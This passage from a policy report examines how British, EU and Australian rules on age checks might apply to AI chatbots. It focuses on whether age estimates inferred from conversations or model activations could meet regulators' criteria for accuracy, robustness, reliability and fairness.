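Chatbots also raise the question of whether their answers are protected speech. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI said she was not prepared to hold at that early stage that they were, and the case settled before a higher court could consider the question. If courts decide that the answers are protected, states will have to defend bans on flattery or simulated romance as limits on speech. If not, the strongest remaining objection will be to the age checks, and a law that lets companies start with an estimate and ask only some adults for proof of age will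 be easier to defend than one that requires proof from everybody.

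## What do British, European and Australian rules demand?

Most British, EU and Australian rules require a result, such as "highly effective" age checks, and leave companies to show that their method achieves it. Estimating a user's age from a conversation could satisfy several of these rules, mainly where the risk to children is low. Britain and the EU expect stronger evidence for pornography and similar material. Many chatbots fall outside the strictest rules because legislators wrote them for social networks and pornography sites.

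| Rule | Legal force | What it fixes | Could an estimate from the conversation count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Binding, with advisory guidance from Ofcom | A result: "highly effective" checks for pornography and similar content | Only with strong evidence, which nobody has published |
| UK Children's Code | Statutory code that explains data-protection law | Certainty about age that rises with risk | Yes, where the risk is low |
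| EU Digital Services Act | Binding, with advisory guidelines from the Commission | A result: proportionate protection of minors | Possibly at medium risk, but not for adult content |
| German youth-protection law | Binding | For the most harmful content, identification and a secure login | Not for that content |
| Australian industry codes | Binding once registered | A result, with examples of methods | Yes, in principle |
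| Australian under-16 rule | Binding, with advisory guidance from eSafety | "Reasonable steps" | As one layer, but ordinary chatbots are outside the rule |

### Which chatbots does British law reach?

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act, even if many children use it.

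Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a company's duties depend on what its chatbot does. A company that publishes pornographic images, video or audio through a chatbot must use highly effective age assurance, keep a written record of its method and publish a summary, as Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* explains. The Act exempts purely written pornography, so these duties don't apply to a companion app whose erotic role-play is all text.

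A site where users publish characters for others to talk to would normally count as a user-to-user service, like a social network. Such a service needs highly effective age checks if it allows pornography or content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A general assistant that searches the web is more likely to count as a search service. Search services have duties to protect children, but Ofcom notes that neither those duties nor the code for search services requires such checks. A company like OpenAI may therefore have to protect children in Britain without having to check which users are children.

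In February 2026 the government announced that all chatbot providers, including those outside the Act, would have to follow the Act's rules on illegal content, DW reported, after users of the chatbot Grok had made sexualised fake images of women and children. In *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to make the change through secondary legislation, which does not need a new Act of Parliament.

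The amendment that Pinsent Masons describes concerns only illegal content, so it would not require anyone to check ages. It could still protect teenagers, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain and a chatbot company would have to guard against it whatever the user's age. The duty would not cover lawful material that is unsuitable for children, such as erotic role-play with a chatbot.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 also lets a minister require specified internet services to keep out children below a set age or restrict their access to particular features. The government plans to use this power for a ban on social media for under-16s, due in spring 2027. The ban will cover ten of the biggest platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, according to *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ofcom's description does not limit the power to social media, so a later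 regulation might cover companion chatbots or a single feature such as romantic role-play.

### Ofcom's four criteria applied to an internal age estimate

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance for Part 3 services* (2025) lists seven methods that can be highly effective: bank records, photo-ID matching, facial age estimation, mobile-network checks, credit cards, digital identity services and email-based estimation. The list is open to additions. A company that uses another method must be able to show that its whole process is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair.

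Ofcom accepts some indirect evidence of age. Email-based estimation, for example, checks where else someone has used an email address, such as with a mortgage lender. A chatbot's internal age estimate is also indirect, but it would have much more trouble meeting the four criteria.

Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age in laboratory tests. Ofcom suggests measuring it with metrics such as the true positive and false positive rates. The Chen probe's high score comes only from role-played conversations, which cannot show how well it would work with real children.

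The guidance also calls for any method that estimates age to use a challenge age, such as the pass mark of 25 used with face scans. The Chen probe cannot apply this rule because it puts everyone from 18 to 64 in one band. A company would have to train a new probe with a boundary at 25, or require a very high probability of adulthood before skipping the second check.

Robustness is how well the method works in real use, including when children try to get round it. Companies must deal with any trick that children can easily use. Typing "I'm 30" is one such trick, and the Llama probe that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested almost always kept to the stated age. The guidance also recommends considering repeated checks, because they can detect shared accounts and correct a mistaken first result. An internal estimate has an advantage here, because a probe can repeat it with every message.

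To be reliable, a method must give the same or similar results for the same or similar inputs, and it must use trustworthy evidence. A probe should give consistent results for identical text, since running it through the same model produces almost the same activations. Zhang and colleagues' text-based system, by contrast, was inconsistent between runs on difficult dialogues. But a company has to retrain and retest its probe whenever it changes the model. Ofcom also expects companies to monitor the method regularly and investigate unexpected results, such as the Gemma probe's drift towards "child" in neutral conversations.

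The second part is harder to meet because a chat contains only what the user chose to write. Ofcom's examples of trustworthy evidence include a document with genuine security features from a recognised country or organisation. If the probe's estimate is based on an age the user gave, the company has in effect relied on self-declaration, which the Act does not count as age assurance. A passing mention of a curfew is better evidence because the user is less likely to have invented it, but no outside body has confirmed it.

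Fairness means avoiding bias between groups. Ofcom expects training and test data to reflect the diversity of the people who will use the service. It suggests checking whether groups receive the same results (outcome parity) and whether the system makes the same number of mistakes about each group (error parity).

Error parity is a more useful test for age estimates. Suppose 20% of users in one group and 10% in another are minors. A perfect estimate would flag twice the share of users in the first group, so it would fail outcome parity despite making no mistakes. Nobody has published either comparison for an age probe. Role-played conversations can't be used for either one, because they weren't written by members of the groups being compared.

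An internal estimate therefore doesn't meet Ofcom's test today. Trials with real children and adults could supply the missing evidence on accuracy and fairness, but users could still lie, and nobody would verify what they write.

### Why Ofcom rejects inference at the door

Ofcom has become more critical of age inference since it wrote this guidance. In July 2026, it reported that the inference systems of some social media services may have failed to identify large numbers of children. It told companies to replace or supplement these systems unless they could prove with reliable evidence that the systems were highly effective. The next day it opened an investigation into whether TikTok was meeting its duty to protect children from harmful content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026).

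Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) adds the objection that a service can infer age only after someone has signed up and used it for a while, so inference can't keep children out. This rules out conversation-based inference and account-level age prediction as the entry check for an adults-only chatbot, however accurate they become.

The objection is weaker when a chatbot starts everyone on the child's version and unlocks adult features later, because a child sees nothing unsuitable while the system gathers evidence. But estimating age is then harder, because it requires positive evidence that a user is an adult.

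In October 2026, Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) set out which checks could support the under-16 ban. *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (Jackson, 2026) lists four: photo-ID matching, digital identity services, bank checks and facial age estimation. The list excludes credit cards, mobile-network checks and email-based estimation because they can show only that someone is at least 18. Ofcom suggests backing up face scans with a second method. Stanciuc reports Ofcom estimates that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID and about 90% have a bank account.

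Inference still has two uses in this plan. Jackson reports that platforms may be able to spare some existing users a check if they already hold accurate and reliable information about those users' ages. An account opened 17 years ago is an obvious candidate. Ofcom also sees inference as a way to find under-16s who have got past the first check, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026).

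Ofcom allows services to rely on age signals from phones and app stores, but only if both the original age check and the way of passing on the result are highly effective. The signal that California will require from 2027 would fail this test if it is based only on a birthday someone typed in.

### The Children's Code ties certainty to risk

Britain's data-protection rules leave more room for an uncertain age estimate. The Children's Code, issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how companies should handle children's data. Courts and the ICO must take the code into account, although it is not a statute. It covers matters such as profiling, advertising and default settings, but does not set general limits on what a chatbot may say to a child.

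According to Ofcom and the ICO's *Age Assurance* (2026), companies can either establish users' ages with a level of certainty that fits the risk from their data processing, or apply the code's protections to everyone. Large-scale profiling of children and targeted marketing are high-risk, so they call for the highest possible certainty.

If a chatbot company wants to use conversations to choose advertisements, an internal age estimate would be far too weak a basis for deciding which users are adults. If the company only keeps old chats so that users can reread them, the risk is lower and an estimate might be enough. The company would still have to show that estimating age from the chats was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult if it could easily give everyone the same protective settings.

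A company that applies the code to everyone should still use the age information it already has. If a conversation strongly suggests that the user is 12, the company cannot ignore this just because its estimate is not proof. The code, much like the cost rule, thus treats weak evidence as a reason to protect the user.

The ICO is stricter about minimum ages. A company that bars children below a certain age generally has no lawful basis for processing their data, so the ICO expects it to keep them out. The ICO gives facial age estimation, digital identity and one-time photo matching as examples of suitable methods for enforcing a minimum age of 13. It considers neither self-declaration nor current forms of profiling effective for this purpose.

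Anthropic's approach to Claude relies on users to state their age, and then on classifiers. Going by the ICO's statement, neither is an effective way to keep minors out. A company that admits teenagers and gives them suitable protections has more freedom to use an uncertain age estimate than one that bans them.

### European platform law

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act legally requires online platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. It does not require them to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor.

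The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at its users' request. A chatbot built into a social network is part of such a platform, but a private conversation with a standalone assistant fits the definition poorly. Article 28 therefore leaves out much ordinary chatbot use, as the British Act does.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how platforms can meet Article 28. They show how the Commission intends to judge compliance, but they do not bind courts or create new duties. The guidelines recommend age verification for pornography, gambling and the sale of products such as alcohol, and for services whose terms require users to be 18 or older because of risks to minors. Age estimation can be enough where a platform has set its own minimum age below 18, or has found a medium risk that milder measures cannot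 address.

The guidelines have no separate category for inference, so an estimate from a conversation would presumably count as age estimation. It might then support limiting younger teenagers' use of a moderately risky feature, but it would not be enough to admit someone to pornographic role-play on a platform.

Lueks and colleagues list five criteria in the guidelines: accuracy, reliability, robustness, non-intrusiveness and non-discrimination. Most resemble Ofcom's, but because non-intrusiveness is one of the main criteria, a platform choosing between two about equally effective methods should use the one that interferes less with users' rights. An internal estimate that the company deletes after each chat could be less intrusive than a document check, but it would have to be about as effective to be preferred for that reason.

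Robustness under the guidelines also depends on the children's ages. A 7-year-old is unlikely to convincingly pretend to be an adult for a whole conversation, while a 16-year-old may do so easily. A classifier could therefore be robust enough to keep young children away from a feature but not robust enough to enforce an age limit of 18.

The guidelines treat the Commission's app as a benchmark for age verification, but platforms may use other methods that meet the same standard. The app proves a user's age without identifying them, which weakens the argument that a company must choose between profiling conversations and collecting passports.

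National law can be more specific. Germany allows pornography online only in closed groups that minors cannot enter, which Lueks and colleagues say requires reliable identification once and secure authentication at every visit. An age estimate from a conversation could not replace the identification. The repeated login is meant to stop a child from using an adult's verified account. For less harmful material that is still unsuitable for younger teenagers, German law accepts lighter measures, including age labels combined with filter software.

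### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act does not require chatbots to check ages, but it limits what companies may do with an age estimate. It prohibits AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to people's age and distorts their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. A companion app could break this rule if it identified lonely 14-year-olds and used this to keep them talking through the night, but it would not break the rule by using the same estimate to switch off romantic role-play.

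The EU AI Act's special rules on sorting people by personal traits apply to systems that use biometric data. The Act bans using such data to deduce certain characteristics, including race, religion and sexual orientation, but age is not among them. It also treats biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight.

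What someone writes is not normally biometric data, so an age estimate from text or activations falls outside these rules. A face scan or an estimate from a child's voice comes much closer to being covered, and might count as high-risk if regulators treat age as a protected characteristic. The rules are therefore stricter for a face scan than for a hidden text classifier, even though the classifier may cover far more people. Data-protection law still applies to both.

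### Australia accepts more methods

Australia regulates companion chatbots directly. Industry groups drafted codes under the country's Online Safety Act, and the eSafety Commissioner registered them, which made them enforceable. The codes that cover AI companions took effect in March 2026. They require companies to assess whether a chatbot could expose children to material such as sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, and to use age assurance or other safeguards depending on the risk.

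The codes' examples of age assurance include photo identification, facial estimation, credit cards, digital identity, confirmation by a parent, and AI that estimates age from relevant data. The last could include a model that estimates age from conversations or a probe that estimates it from activations. Of the rules compared here, the codes most clearly leave room for age inference, but a company would still have to show that the method was appropriate for its chatbot.

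That opening may not last, because the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published as a draft in September, would create a general digital duty of care and repeal the industry codes and standards made under the current law. The codes remain in force until Parliament passes such a bill.

Australia's separate under-16 rule for social media requires platforms to take reasonable steps to enforce the age limit. It applies to services with a significant purpose of letting users interact with one another. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time does not fit that description.

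eSafety's interpretation of the rule is still relevant because its guidance accepts age inference as one layer in a series of checks. A platform can start with information it already holds, act if the evidence is strong, and otherwise ask for a face scan or another check. The platform may not rely on self-declaration alone, and the law forbids making government identification the only option. Britain also lets platforms combine methods, but it expects a highly effective check before a new user enters.

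### No agreed error rate

In their November 2026 study of children's speech, Stewart and colleagues reviewed regulations including the British Online Safety Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and found that none specifies an acceptable error rate. Ofcom explains in *Age checks to protect children online* that it decided against a numerical threshold, such as 99% accuracy, for now, but may add one as testing methods and industry standards develop. The five EU criteria and Australia's "reasonable steps" don't contain a number either.

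New York's rules for social media feeds supply such a rate, so Stewart and colleagues' claim that no regulation does is too broad.

Stewart and colleagues had no legal limit to apply, so they chose their own. They allowed a model to judge at most 5% of the children to be over 13 and at most 1% to be over 18. Only three of the twelve combinations of model and recording type met the first limit, and two met the second. A company can't tell from the British, EU or Australian rules whether a regulator would choose stricter or looser limits.

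Rules without numbers give companies room to choose. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the BBC that strict rules for pornography sites had not worked in other countries, Stanciuc reports. But without numbers, a company and a regulator can disagree about whether a result is good enough, such as the 12% of minors whom OpenAI's system reportedly classed as adults.

A numerical limit would settle that dispute only if everyone used a suitable test. If a regulator demanded 98% accuracy and accepted role-played conversations as evidence, the Chen probe and a simple word counter would both pass, and nobody would know how many real 15-year-olds each one misses.
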